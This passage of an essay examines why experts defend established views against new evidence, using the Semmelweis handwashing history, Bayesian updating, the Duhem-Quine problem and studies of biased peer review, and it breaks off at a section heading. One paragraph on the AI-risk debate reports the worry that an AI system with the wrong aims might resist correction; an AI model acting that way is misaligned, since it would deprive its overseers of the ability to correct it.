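# Why experts defend established views against new evidence, and how reputation shapes what they say about AI risk

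## What it means for an expert to resist new evidence

Experts sometimes keep an established view after evidence against it has appeared. Historians, psychologists, philosophers and economists have studied this habit, and they disagree about how often it is a fault. An expert who doubts a surprising result may simply know how often such results turn out to be wrong. The expert may also be protecting a belief or a reputation. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because the expert may give the same reasons in each case. Popular writers call the faulty kind of resistance the "Semmelweis reflex", after a doctor in Vienna whose colleagues rejected his findings on handwashing, though historians now doubt much of the usual story.

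### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital ran two maternity clinics. From 1841, doctors and medical students staffed one, and midwives and their pupils staffed the other. The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived. The death rate from childbed fever, an infection that set in shortly after birth, was about three times as high in the doctors' clinic as in the midwives' clinic.

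Ignaz Semmelweis, the senior assistant there, went through the accepted causes and found that they applied equally to both clinics. Then a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student pricked his finger during an autopsy, and the findings on his body matched those on the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying decaying matter from the morgue on their hands. In May 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) reports that the fever had killed between 238 and 521 women a year in the doctors' clinic before the washing began. In 1848, the first full year of washing, it killed 45.

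Klein, Semmelweis's chief, did decline to extend his appointment in 1849, but the evidence is shakier for the rest of the popular story, in which the profession refused to believe Semmelweis and went back to its old ways, and the deaths returned. Jadraque and Carter (2017) re-examined the monthly figures in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract ... was terminated?*. While Semmelweis supervised the handwashing, 142 of 6,495 women died, or 2.19 per cent. Under his successor, Carl Braun, from April 1849 to December 1853, they count 66 more deaths than that rate would have produced (95 per cent interval 11 to 122), whereas a return to the 1846 death rate would have meant about 2,200 more. They infer that Braun continued the handwashing, as he claimed.

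The inference is indirect, since other things also affect mortality, and their series stops at the end of 1853. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, report that the mortality rate in the doctors' clinic reached 9.1 per cent in 1854, and they think the washing had become half-hearted by then. So the popular story may be partly right about 1854, but it looks wrong about the nearly five years before.

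Some of the stories about Semmelweis himself are also legend. Barron Lerner, in *Searching for Semmelweis*, mentions a museum display with a tribute that the surgeon Joseph Lister never made, and versions of the story in which Semmelweis dies of the disease that killed his patients. One modern biographer blamed Semmelweis's "passionate arrogance" for the rejection of his ideas. Jadraque and Carter find little sign of arrogance in his Vienna years, when a fellow student thought him a jolly companion.

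### Three readings of the rejection

Doubts about Semmelweis's evidence were more reasonable than their reputation suggests. His ally Ferdinand von Hebra published the first figures in December 1847, showing deaths falling from 18 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Kadar and Croft point out that the 18 per cent came from two terrible months, April and May 1847. In each of the three months before those, with no chlorine in use, the rate had been under 4 per cent. The 2.45 per cent was an average that hid new outbreaks that autumn. The fever had also always come and gone in waves, and in 1841 alone the monthly rate ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, attributed the result to fluctuation and doubted that a trace of matter under a fingernail could kill anyone.

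Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had seen the washing begin, published better figures in April 1849, giving the yearly deaths up to 1848. (Accounts that date the publication of the 1848 result to 1861, including Lynøe and colleagues', overlook his article.) The editors of the *Gazette médicale de Paris* accepted that deaths had fallen but rejected the inference that washing was the cause, writing that the drop "could be due to a completely different circumstance". Kadar and Croft find the same objection in archival documents on Johann Klein. Even a sympathiser, a young doctor from Kiel, wrote home that one could safely say the deaths fell after the washing, but could not yet say with certainty that they fell because of it. Semmelweis took the objection seriously enough to spend parts of 1849 and 1850 trying to produce the disease in rabbits.

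By 1849, though, the doubt is harder to defend. A natural swing in the epidemic should have affected both clinics, but in 1848 the long-standing gap between them closed, with death rates of 1.27 per cent in the doctors' clinic and 1.33 per cent in the midwives'. Wieger had also reported that when the hospital once swapped the two clinics' wards, the higher death rate moved with the doctors to their new ward.

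Other parts of the record are consistent with physicians protecting a belief. In *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)*, published a year before his paper with Croft, Kadar (2019) instead attributed the rejection mainly to the doctrine's conflict with every existing theory of the disease. Physicians of the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the changes they found at autopsy, and they assumed that a disease had many causes. Semmelweis insisted that childbed fever had exactly one, and eventually wrote that cause into his definition of the disease. Braun listed thirty causes and put infection from cadavers twenty-eighth, although he gave it nearly a third of his discussion.

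A doctor who thought as Braun did could accept every figure from Vienna and still keep his theory by supposing that the washing had dealt with one cause among thirty. This is explaining away, which here means accounting for unwelcome evidence without giving up the main belief. Whether it was also a mistake depends on how good the case for the single cause was. Dana Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than philosophers have assumed, and that the rejection of his theory is therefore not very puzzling. Kadar and Croft dispute one of her grounds, that he had already announced and abandoned two earlier versions of the theory. They say he never published any such versions.

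Experts may also resist new evidence to protect their standing. Klein became professor in 1823 and introduced cadaver dissection into obstetric training. The death rate, which had been around 1 per cent, passed 7 per cent that same year. Lynøe and colleagues argue that accepting Semmelweis's results would have made the physicians responsible for thousands of deaths and meant admitting that midwives were safer. The faculty set up a commission to examine the results but left Klein off it. He protested, and the ministry stopped the commission from starting work.

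This shows that Klein had a motive to resist Semmelweis, but not that he acted on it. He also had other motives, because younger professors were using Semmelweis's success against Klein in a fight for control of the medical school. Lynøe and colleagues also point to Lister, who quickly won acceptance for an antiseptic spray that treated the air above the wound and didn't imply that surgeons' hands were to blame. But Lister published after Louis Pasteur had proposed that microorganisms cause disease, so his theory was better as well as more flattering to surgeons.

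### Putting the disagreement into numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it easier to see what the Paris editors were disputing. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the odds.

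An imaginary obstetrician in 1849 puts the odds that doctors' hands are the main carrier of childbed fever at 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. (The figures here are invented.) He reads that only 45 women died in 1848. He thinks a year with so few deaths had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 6 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.06 = 10, which makes his new odds 10 to 20, or 1 to 2. His probability has risen a long way, from 5 per cent to 33 per cent, but he still thinks the claim is probably wrong.

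Suppose a colleague in Paris starts from the same odds but thinks epidemics are so erratic that the deaths had a 30 per cent chance of falling that far even if the claim was false. His likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, and he ends at 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. Both men have followed the rule, and they differ only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is false.

More evidence can narrow the difference. Suppose both men learn that the gap between the two clinics has closed and, after allowing for what they already know about 1848, judge this five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The obstetrician's odds that the claim is true rise to 5 to 2, or 71 per cent, and his colleague's rise to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

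The rule does not supply the inputs, so bias can affect how people choose them. Two doctors whose calculations are identical on paper may have chosen 30 per cent for different reasons: one has studied the records of past epidemics, and the other does not want the conclusion that 6 per cent would lead to. The second doctor is engaged in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered, usually without noticing, by the conclusion one wants to reach.

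### What would tell the readings apart

Since a single argument will not separate the readings, an observer has to look at how the expert behaves across several situations. In their pure forms the readings predict different things:

| What to observe | Reasonable doubt | Protection of a belief | Protection of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to equally strong evidence in favour of the expert's view | Same scrutiny, same weight | Less scrutiny, more weight | Even-handed in private, lopsided in public |
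| Private and public statements | They agree | They agree | They differ |
| Stated view once reputation is no longer at stake | Stays put until new evidence comes | Stays put | Moves towards the private view |

Two pieces of evidence are equally strong in opposite directions if their likelihood ratios are reciprocals, such as 10 for a claim and 1/10 against it. An expert at even odds who would move to 10 to 1 on the first but only to 1 to 2 on the second is weighing them unequally. We could test Braun for this by checking whether he asked for the same proof of the other twenty-nine causes as he did of the twenty-eighth.

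Comparing private and public statements is useful for studying supporters as well as critics. Josef Skoda and Karl Rokitansky, eminent professors usually described as Semmelweis's allies, never mentioned him in their lectures or published work after he left Vienna, even when they discussed childbed fever. Jadraque and Carter suspect that they had not really accepted his theory but had found his results useful against Klein. If so, their public support went further than their private belief.

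All of these tests are imperfect. People who repeat a position to protect their reputation can come to believe it, which leaves no gap between what they say and what they think. Reputation also rarely stops mattering while everything else stays the same. Death is the most final way for it to stop mattering, and the physicist Max Planck thought science depended on experts dying. Planck's principle is the claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a younger generation grows up with it, not because the opponents change their minds. Since this is a claim about who changes their mind and when, researchers can check it against the historical record, and several have.

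### Believing, asserting and acting

So far "resisting evidence" has covered what an expert believes and how confidently, what the expert asserts in print or to colleagues, and how the expert acts, by washing or not washing. Bias can affect any one of these without affecting the others.

Braun, the clearest example, argued against Semmelweis's theory throughout his career. Yet by his own account he enforced chlorine washing strictly and extended it to the midwives' clinic, where Semmelweis had not required it. He also wanted to bar students who had touched a cadaver from examining women on the same day. The Philadelphia obstetrician Charles Meigs scoffed at the idea that doctors spread the fever, but an essay in the medical history volume *Orvostörténeti közlemények 62-63* (1971) cites reports that he taught the value of clean hands and clothes and practised what he taught.

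This need not be hypocrisy. Braun denied that cadavers were the only cause, and he could do so while guarding against them as one cause. The imaginary doctor in Paris, who gives the theory a 9 per cent chance, should also wash his hands, since chlorine is cheap and the possible gain is large. What people do depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so their conduct is a rough guide to their beliefs. What they say can be a worse guide. A doctor might privately give the theory a 33 per cent chance but publicly call it nonsense because his chief is in the room. His belief would be reasonable, but his testimony would mislead anyone who had nothing else to go on.

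### The dispute over AI risk

Outsiders are in roughly that position with AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction or the loss of human control. Researchers who worry about it argue that developers may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers intend, and that a system with the wrong aims might resist correction. Sceptics reply that such systems are a long way off, that engineers will fix the faults as they appear, or that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Vienna had two clinics to compare and yearly deaths to count, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. Much of the existing evidence takes technical training to interpret, and a good part of it is held by companies that sell the technology. Legislators and voters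 therefore rely on what experts tell them, and have to guess from it what the experts believe. Experts on both sides have reputations at stake, since some made their names by building the technology and others by warning about it. A few, such as the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, have publicly changed their position.

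## When explaining away a surprising result is reasonable

An outsider can't conclude much just from seeing an expert explain away a result, because good scientists do it too. Any experiment tests several assumptions at once. Robinson, Williams and colleagues give an example in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*. A researcher who believes that coffee makes people alert measures alertness with a game and finds that players do worse after drinking coffee. Many people would keep the belief about coffee and say that the game was a bad measure, since coffee also makes some players jittery.

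The claim that the game measures alertness is an auxiliary assumption, which the researcher needs to draw a prediction from the main belief. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, whom Gershman (2018) quotes in *How to never be wrong*, wrote that a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, and that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to every belief, including those of mathematics and logic. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. It is worrying because an expert could apparently keep any belief for ever by blaming an auxiliary assumption each time.

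### Two planets and a loose cable

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that the planet strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would account for the whole discrepancy. Observers found the planet, Neptune, a year later. Astronomers had wrongly assumed that they already knew of every body large enough to affect Uranus's orbit noticeably, and the discovery strengthened Newton's theory.

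Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates around the Sun, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. He again blamed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there is no such planet. Einstein's general relativity explains Mercury's motion without one, so this time the main belief, Newton's theory, was wrong.

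Le Verrier used both excuses to defend the same theory, and they had the same form. After Neptune was discovered, he even had some reason to expect another planet. So we can't tell whether an excuse is good from its form. Both of his gave astronomers something to look for, and the difference was that they found Neptune but never found the second planet.

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that particles called neutrinos had travelled from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in central Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. Relativity does not allow this. Most physicists suspected the timing equipment before anyone could say what was wrong with it, and within months the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Their suspicion was reasonable even before the fault was found, because so much evidence supported relativity. But it was still a guess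 that had to be tested, and the tests could have shown that the equipment was working properly.

Gershman describes how a check settled a 1920s dispute between Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson, who ran similar experiments on radioactivity. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which would mean charged particles were hitting it, but Rutherford's assistants did not. Each side could blame the other's observers. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then tested Pettersson's assistants when no particles could reach the screen, and they reported flashes at the same rate as before.

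### How to divide the blame

Bayes' rule gives a way to divide the blame before such a check. Take an expert who gives a main belief a probability of 0.90 and an auxiliary assumption, say that the instrument works, a probability of 0.60. The two are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the other. A result then comes in that is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. (The figures are invented.)

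| Main belief | Auxiliary | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The result eliminates the top row. The other rows add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 makes them add up to 1 again. The probability of the main belief falls from 0.90 to 0.78, while the probability of the auxiliary falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The expert should therefore say that the instrument probably failed and be somewhat less sure of the main belief.

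If the auxiliary assumption had started at a probability of 0.95, the same result would have lowered the main belief to 0.31. An expert with a well-tested instrument therefore can't blame the instrument as easily for a surprising result.

The philosopher Michael Strevens published a general formula for such cases in 2001, which Gershman sets out. Write *h* for the main belief, *a* for the auxiliary and *d* for the result. Then:

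P(h given d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

With the figures above, this is 0.90 × 0.40 / 0.46, or 0.78. The odds form of Bayes' rule is simpler, because the likelihood ratio is the probability that the auxiliary is false. The expert's odds of 9 to 1 become 9 × 0.40, or 3.6 to 1.

The formula also fits the neutrino case. Suppose a physicist in 2011 gave relativity a 0.9999 probability of being correct and the OPERA timing 0.95. After the announcement, those probabilities would be about 0.998 and 0.002. A physicist could respect the OPERA team, believe beforehand that their timing was very probably sound, and still be almost certain afterwards that it was wrong.

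Checking the excuse matters as much. In the first example, if engineers find that the instrument was broken, the probability of the main belief returns to 0.90, because the result no longer has any bearing on it. If the instrument was working, that probability drops to zero. Real cases are never this clear, because there are always other auxiliary assumptions to blame. But an expert who offers an excuse ought to want someone to check it, and reluctance to have it checked is a bad sign.

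The formula assumes that the surprising result is at least as likely when the main belief is true and the auxiliary false as when the main belief is false. A new planet of the right size in the right place would make the observed wobble of Uranus almost certain, which fits this assumption. A vague excuse, such as an unspecified fault in the apparatus, protects the main belief much less than a specific one, because apparatus can go wrong in many ways and few of them would produce this particular reading. If a broken instrument would give the reading only one time in ten, but the reading would be certain if the main belief were false, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.04, and the probability of the main belief falls from 0.90 to 0.26.

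Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that restating the problem in Bayesian terms does not help anyone decide which assumption to reject, even though scientists regularly face such problems and often solve them. The objection has some merit. The formula protects an expert with an undeserved 0.9999 as much as one who has earned it, and Chadwick settled his dispute by running a test, without needing anybody's prior odds. The formula is more useful for checking whether an expert's excuse fits the confidence they claimed to have in the instrument before the surprising result.

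### One excuse and a series of them

Now suppose the main belief fails three times, and each time the expert blames a different, independent auxiliary assumption that had looked 60 per cent likely to hold. Confidence in the belief should fall from 0.90 to 0.78, then to 0.59, and then to 0.37. The expert now needs all three auxiliaries to have been false, and the chance of that at the outset was 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40, or about 6 per cent. An expert who explains each failure and returns to 0.90 before the next has made a mistake, even if each explanation is reasonable by itself. The same applies to AI forecasters, sceptical or worried, who find a new reason for each failed forecast.

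Repeated failures don't add up in the same way when one excuse covers them all. If one faulty telescope produced all three readings, the second and third add nothing once the expert has allowed for the fault, and confidence in the belief stays at 0.78. Such an excuse is sometimes fair, but it is also the easiest kind to make, because the expert only has to discredit a source once to dismiss everything that comes from it. Gershman cites the tobacco industry, which for years tried to undermine faith in all the research on smoking and health. An excuse that covers a whole field's results needs a correspondingly thorough check, because no later result from that field will count against it.

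People seem to sense the difference. In an experiment by Weber and Crocker, which Gershman describes, people read about members of a group. They revised their stereotype of the group more when the traits that didn't fit it were spread over many members than when they were concentrated in a few. A single excuse is enough to set aside a few odd individuals, but many slightly odd ones would each need their own.

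The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that historians should judge how a theory changes over time, and not only how it handles one result. He described scientists as working in research programmes, each with a hard core of beliefs that its members won't give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos thought this normal. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate results already known. Proposing Neptune was a progressive adjustment. Critics cite a defence of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, as a degenerating one. When an experiment by Michelson and Morley appeared to contradict the ether, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that it had electrical effects of exactly the right size to keep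 the experiment from detecting it. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsification the mark of science, complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

Lakatos did not put his distinction in terms of probability, but it fits the arithmetic well. The expert whose confidence fell to 0.37 after three excuses can still recover it. If the third excuse leads to a new prediction that is ten times as likely to succeed if the main belief is true as if it is false, and the prediction succeeds, confidence in the belief rises back to 0.85. An expert whose excuses never lead to such a prediction cannot regain confidence this way.

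This distinction is hard to apply because there is no set time by which a programme must explain an anomaly. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus went unexplained for decades, and astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory all that time. A programme that looks degenerating may only be slow. Until the anomaly is explained, though, an observer can reasonably ask the expert to be less confident.

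### Whether ordinary reasoning works like this

Gershman, a psychologist, uses Strevens's formula to argue that much everyday stubbornness could be rational. He thinks even people who reasoned perfectly would resist contrary evidence if they started out confident and looked for a small number of explanations, each of which made the surprising result nearly certain. Some evidence suggests that people do think this way. When four-year-olds see a cause work only some of the time, they tend to infer that something hidden is blocking it rather than attribute the failures to chance.

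A more direct test, by Dorfman and colleagues, had people play prospectors who chose between two mines, each with its own fixed chance of yielding gold. In one version, the experimenters said that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace the mine's contents with gold. In the other, a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Players who know about the bandit can blame him when they find rocks, so they should learn less from them than players in the tycoon version, where rocks can only have come from the mine itself. Players did learn more from bad outcomes in the tycoon version, as the Bayesian account predicts. Overall, they also learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, which might be a bias or might come from optimistic prior expectations.

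This doesn't show that stubborn people are usually rational, and Gershman doesn't claim it does. He says that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and that nobody had yet systematically measured people's starting beliefs and checked whether they revise them correctly. His account also covers conspiracy theorists, who hold elaborate sets of auxiliary hypotheses that fit the observed facts perfectly. Being rational on this account therefore only means that a person's conclusions follow from their starting assumptions, which may be absurd.

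### How the same evidence can push two people apart

In the cases so far, a result that counts against the main belief has always weakened it somewhat. It is harder to see how someone could reasonably become *more* confident after seeing evidence that partly goes against them. When two people with opposing views see the same evidence and both become more confident, psychologists call it belief polarization. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argue that this can be reasonable, depending on what else the two people believe, though many have treated it as plainly irrational.

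Their simplest example is a half-finished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two onlookers agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. Neither has made a reasoning error. If they had agreed about who was playing white and differed only in their initial opinions of who was the better player, seeing the board would have had to shift both opinions in the same direction.

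Jern and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both became more convinced of their views after reading two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. They imagine two readers, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks there is a 0.80 chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 0.20 chance that most experts agree with her. Bob thinks there is a 0.20 chance that it deters crime and a 0.80 chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study is correct nine times in ten when the expert consensus is right, but only half the time when the consensus is wrong, because the researchers are biased.

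Alice and Bob both read one study for deterrence and one against. If the consensus is right, the probability of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The conflicting results are therefore evidence to both readers that the experts are mistaken. Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence, so her probability for deterrence rises to 0.88. Bob thinks they accept it, so his falls to 0.12.

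This shows that polarization can be reasonable, but as Jern and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the people in the death-penalty experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob. To test whether people ever do, they showed 417 online recruits a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two from each of two classes, and then gave them contradictory test results for a patient. For some recruits, the chart gave good reason to dismiss one result as a fluke and become surer of the original diagnosis. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of those recruits became more certain, against 22 per cent in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems about right, since some people polarize when they should but many don't follow the rule at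 all.

Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, raises a deeper problem. Someone who follows the standard Bayesian rule can't expect in advance that new evidence will move a belief in a particular direction. If Alice already knew that the next two studies would conflict and take her to 0.88, she should be at 0.88 today. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. Yet people often can predict which way their beliefs will move, for instance when they settle among others who share a political outlook. Dorst doesn't conclude that such people are irrational, but he thinks defending them requires more than the standard rule. This suggests that if experts can say beforehand that next year's results will leave them more confident, whatever the results are, they are not using those results as evidence.

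### Kelly's defence of reading hostile evidence harder

Much of what experts do with unwelcome results involves no calculation. They read the paper again and look for what is wrong with it, and they rarely take such trouble over a paper they like. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), offers the best-known philosophical defence of people who do this. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

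1. People examine evidence against their views harder than evidence in favour.
2. Harder examination turns up real flaws, and plausible rival explanations, that a lighter reading would miss.
3. A real flaw or a plausible rival weakens the evidence, whatever made the person look for it.
4. A belief is reasonable if it fits everything the person has to go on, including the flaws and rivals that he or she knows about.
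5. So people who examine hostile evidence harder, and grow more confident as a result, may hold reasonable beliefs.

Kelly contrasts the behavior of people in the polarization experiments with a cruder habit he calls Kripkean dogmatism, after a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. A dogmatist reasons that since a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores the evidence. Gilbert Harman explained that this is a mistake because new evidence may remove the justification for the belief, and with it the justification for calling the evidence misleading. Kelly thinks the people in the experiments did better, because they paid more attention to the study that challenged their view and their criticisms of it were often sound. His account of their behavior comes from psychology, so his argument depends on the psychologists having described the process correctly. He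 reopened the question in a later talk, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, in light of newer research.

Kelly uses an imagined example to show that the motive for looking for a flaw in an argument doesn't matter. Socrates argues to Cebes that people have immortal souls, but Cebes is sure they don't. If Cebes rejected the argument simply because he rejects its conclusion, that would be dogmatism. But he might be so sure the argument has a hidden flaw that he goes over it with unusual care and finds one. The flaw is then his reason for rejecting the argument, and it would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal souls.

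Kelly holds that how far evidence supports a hypothesis also depends on which alternative explanations a person is aware of. The fit between animals and their surroundings was better evidence for a divine designer before Darwin offered another explanation. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who already believes the penalty deters murder will probably accept that explanation and stop there. A doubter will keep looking and may well find something else that could explain the gap. If so, the doubter is right to change their view less than the believer does.

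One objection is that a fair-minded person would scrutinize both sides equally. Kelly replies that how long to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question, which can depend on how busy one is, while how confident to be depends on the evidence one ends up with. He adds that scientists put far more effort into examining results that don't fit the accepted theory than results that do, and nobody thinks this unreasonable. The comparison with scientists is weaker than it looks, as he partly allows, because an accepted theory in a mature science has usually survived a lot of testing, and one person's opinion may not have.

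Another objection is that the order in which someone reads the evidence should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. Two people could read the same two studies in opposite orders, each adopt the view of the study they read first, find flaws in the other, and end up disagreeing. Kelly accepts that order shouldn't matter, and uses this principle himself against psychologists who think a well-supported view entitles its holder to give contrary studies less weight. But he says the two readers don't violate it, because they no longer have the same evidence. They share the data, but each knows of flaws and alternative explanations that the other doesn't. He grants that luck partly determines which evidence a person ends up with, but isn't convinced that this makes the belief unreasonable.

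Kelly accepts the most damaging objection, which is that people who look for flaws mainly in studies that contradict their beliefs end up with a lopsided collection of known flaws. He compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold from a single informant, who passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. A listener who doesn't know this can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but has to reconsider on finding out. Kelly says that people who know they scrutinize opposing evidence more closely should likewise be less confident in the beliefs that this favors.

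That concession matters more for experts than for most people. Scientists who have reviewed papers for twenty years almost certainly know that reviewers are harder on results they dislike. They also know which studies were read closely. If nobody has looked for flaws in the favourable studies, the absence of known flaws is weak evidence that those studies are sound. They can correct for this by rereading the favourable studies as though the results had come out the other way, which is tedious but simple.

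## How experts protect a belief they already hold

Rereading the favourable studies only helps people who know they have been reading unevenly, and many don't. Psychologists have proposed four mechanisms that could cause this. People may check unexpected results harder, reason towards the conclusions they want, keep their beliefs consistent with their past actions, or side with their group. One person could do all four at once. But the mechanisms lead to different predictions about who will resist evidence and when, and repeated tests have supported some much better than others.

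### Selective scrutiny

An expectation is enough to make people scrutinize evidence selectively. They accept results they expected and look for faults in results they didn't. Someone who expects bad news should therefore look for faults in good news, even while hoping it is true, which a person reasoning towards a hoped-for conclusion would not do.

The best-known evidence comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which reports the death-penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues reinterpreted with Alice and Bob. The researchers recruited 48 undergraduates, half from each side of the debate, and had each of them read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the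 penalty. Half the students read that the before-and-after study showed the penalty deterred murder and the comparison of neighbours showed the opposite. The other half read the same studies with the results swapped. Students tended to rate the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, regardless of which method it used.

The uneven ratings have held up better than the polarization. Lord and colleagues had asked the students how much their opinions had changed, and people can be poor judges of that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found that readers strongly favoured essays on their own side. Their participants also reported becoming more extreme about capital punishment, but their attitudes measured before and after reading showed no such shift. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes: Is Polarization the Norm?*, a later test,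 found that polarization was not the norm. A few people moved from a moderate view to an extreme one, but others who seemed to polarize had started out neutral and were forming an opinion for the first time.

The psychologist Stephanie Anglin has found that people revise their beliefs more when the evidence is strong, according to HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025). Two conflicting studies of similar quality don't give anyone much reason to change their mind. So while it is fair to say that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, the common claim that contrary evidence usually makes them hold their beliefs more firmly goes too far.

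### Scientists judging other scientists' work

Undergraduates have no training in criminology, and scientists might judge methods more consistently. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for doing well in class. Other psychologists had recently argued that rewards make children lose interest in things they would otherwise enjoy. Mahoney wrote a fake manuscript about a study that gave preschool children toys for solving puzzles and measured their interest after the rewards stopped. In one version, the results favoured rewards. In another, he swapped the labels on the graph so that the results counted against rewards. The introduction and methods stayed the same. Some reviewers saw no results and had to judge the paper on its question and methods.

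He got 67 reviews back. The ratings below run from 0 to 6, with 6 the most favourable.

| | Results favoured rewards | Results counted against rewards | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

Mahoney made the error by accident, writing that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers who disliked the results were much more likely to catch it. Kelly's defence of hostile reading relies on this pattern, because the flaw they caught was real. The pattern also has a drawback, since most reviewers who liked the results missed the flaw.

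The numbers are small, however. Only 14 reviewers read the unfavourable paper, of whom 10 caught the error, and 12 read the favourable one, of whom 3 caught it. The pattern reversed in two more groups, who read papers with ambiguous results. In those groups, 54 per cent of reviewers caught the error when the discussion section favoured rewards and 29 per cent did when it opposed them. Mahoney also guessed the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and he didn't send the paper to any critics of behaviourism for comparison.

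Reviewers might simply prefer papers that find an effect, whatever they believe. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions were the same except that one reported a positive main finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its identical methods lower marks. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a more recent experiment that found a similar preference, but not a huge one. Such a preference can't fully explain Mahoney's result, because his unfavourable paper also reported an effect, but in the direction the reviewers didn't want.

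In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) first found that advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong. He then tested both sides of a dispute by writing to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics of the paranormal, of whom about 38 and 30 per cent replied, respectively. A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), describes the materials as a report of an invented telepathy experiment, with good or bad methods and positive or negative results. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results supported their view. The sceptics did so slightly more, though the difference could easily have been due to chance (p < 0.10).

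Koehler's result doesn't prove that either camp was unreasonable. A sceptic who thinks telepathy is nearly impossible has grounds to suspect a hidden flaw in a study that finds it, for the reasons Strevens's formula describes. But a sceptic could also rate the study poorly because they want telepathy to be false. The reviewers in these experiments mostly expected the result they wanted, so we can't tell from their ratings whether their expectations or their wishes affected them.

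### Reasoning towards the conclusion one wants

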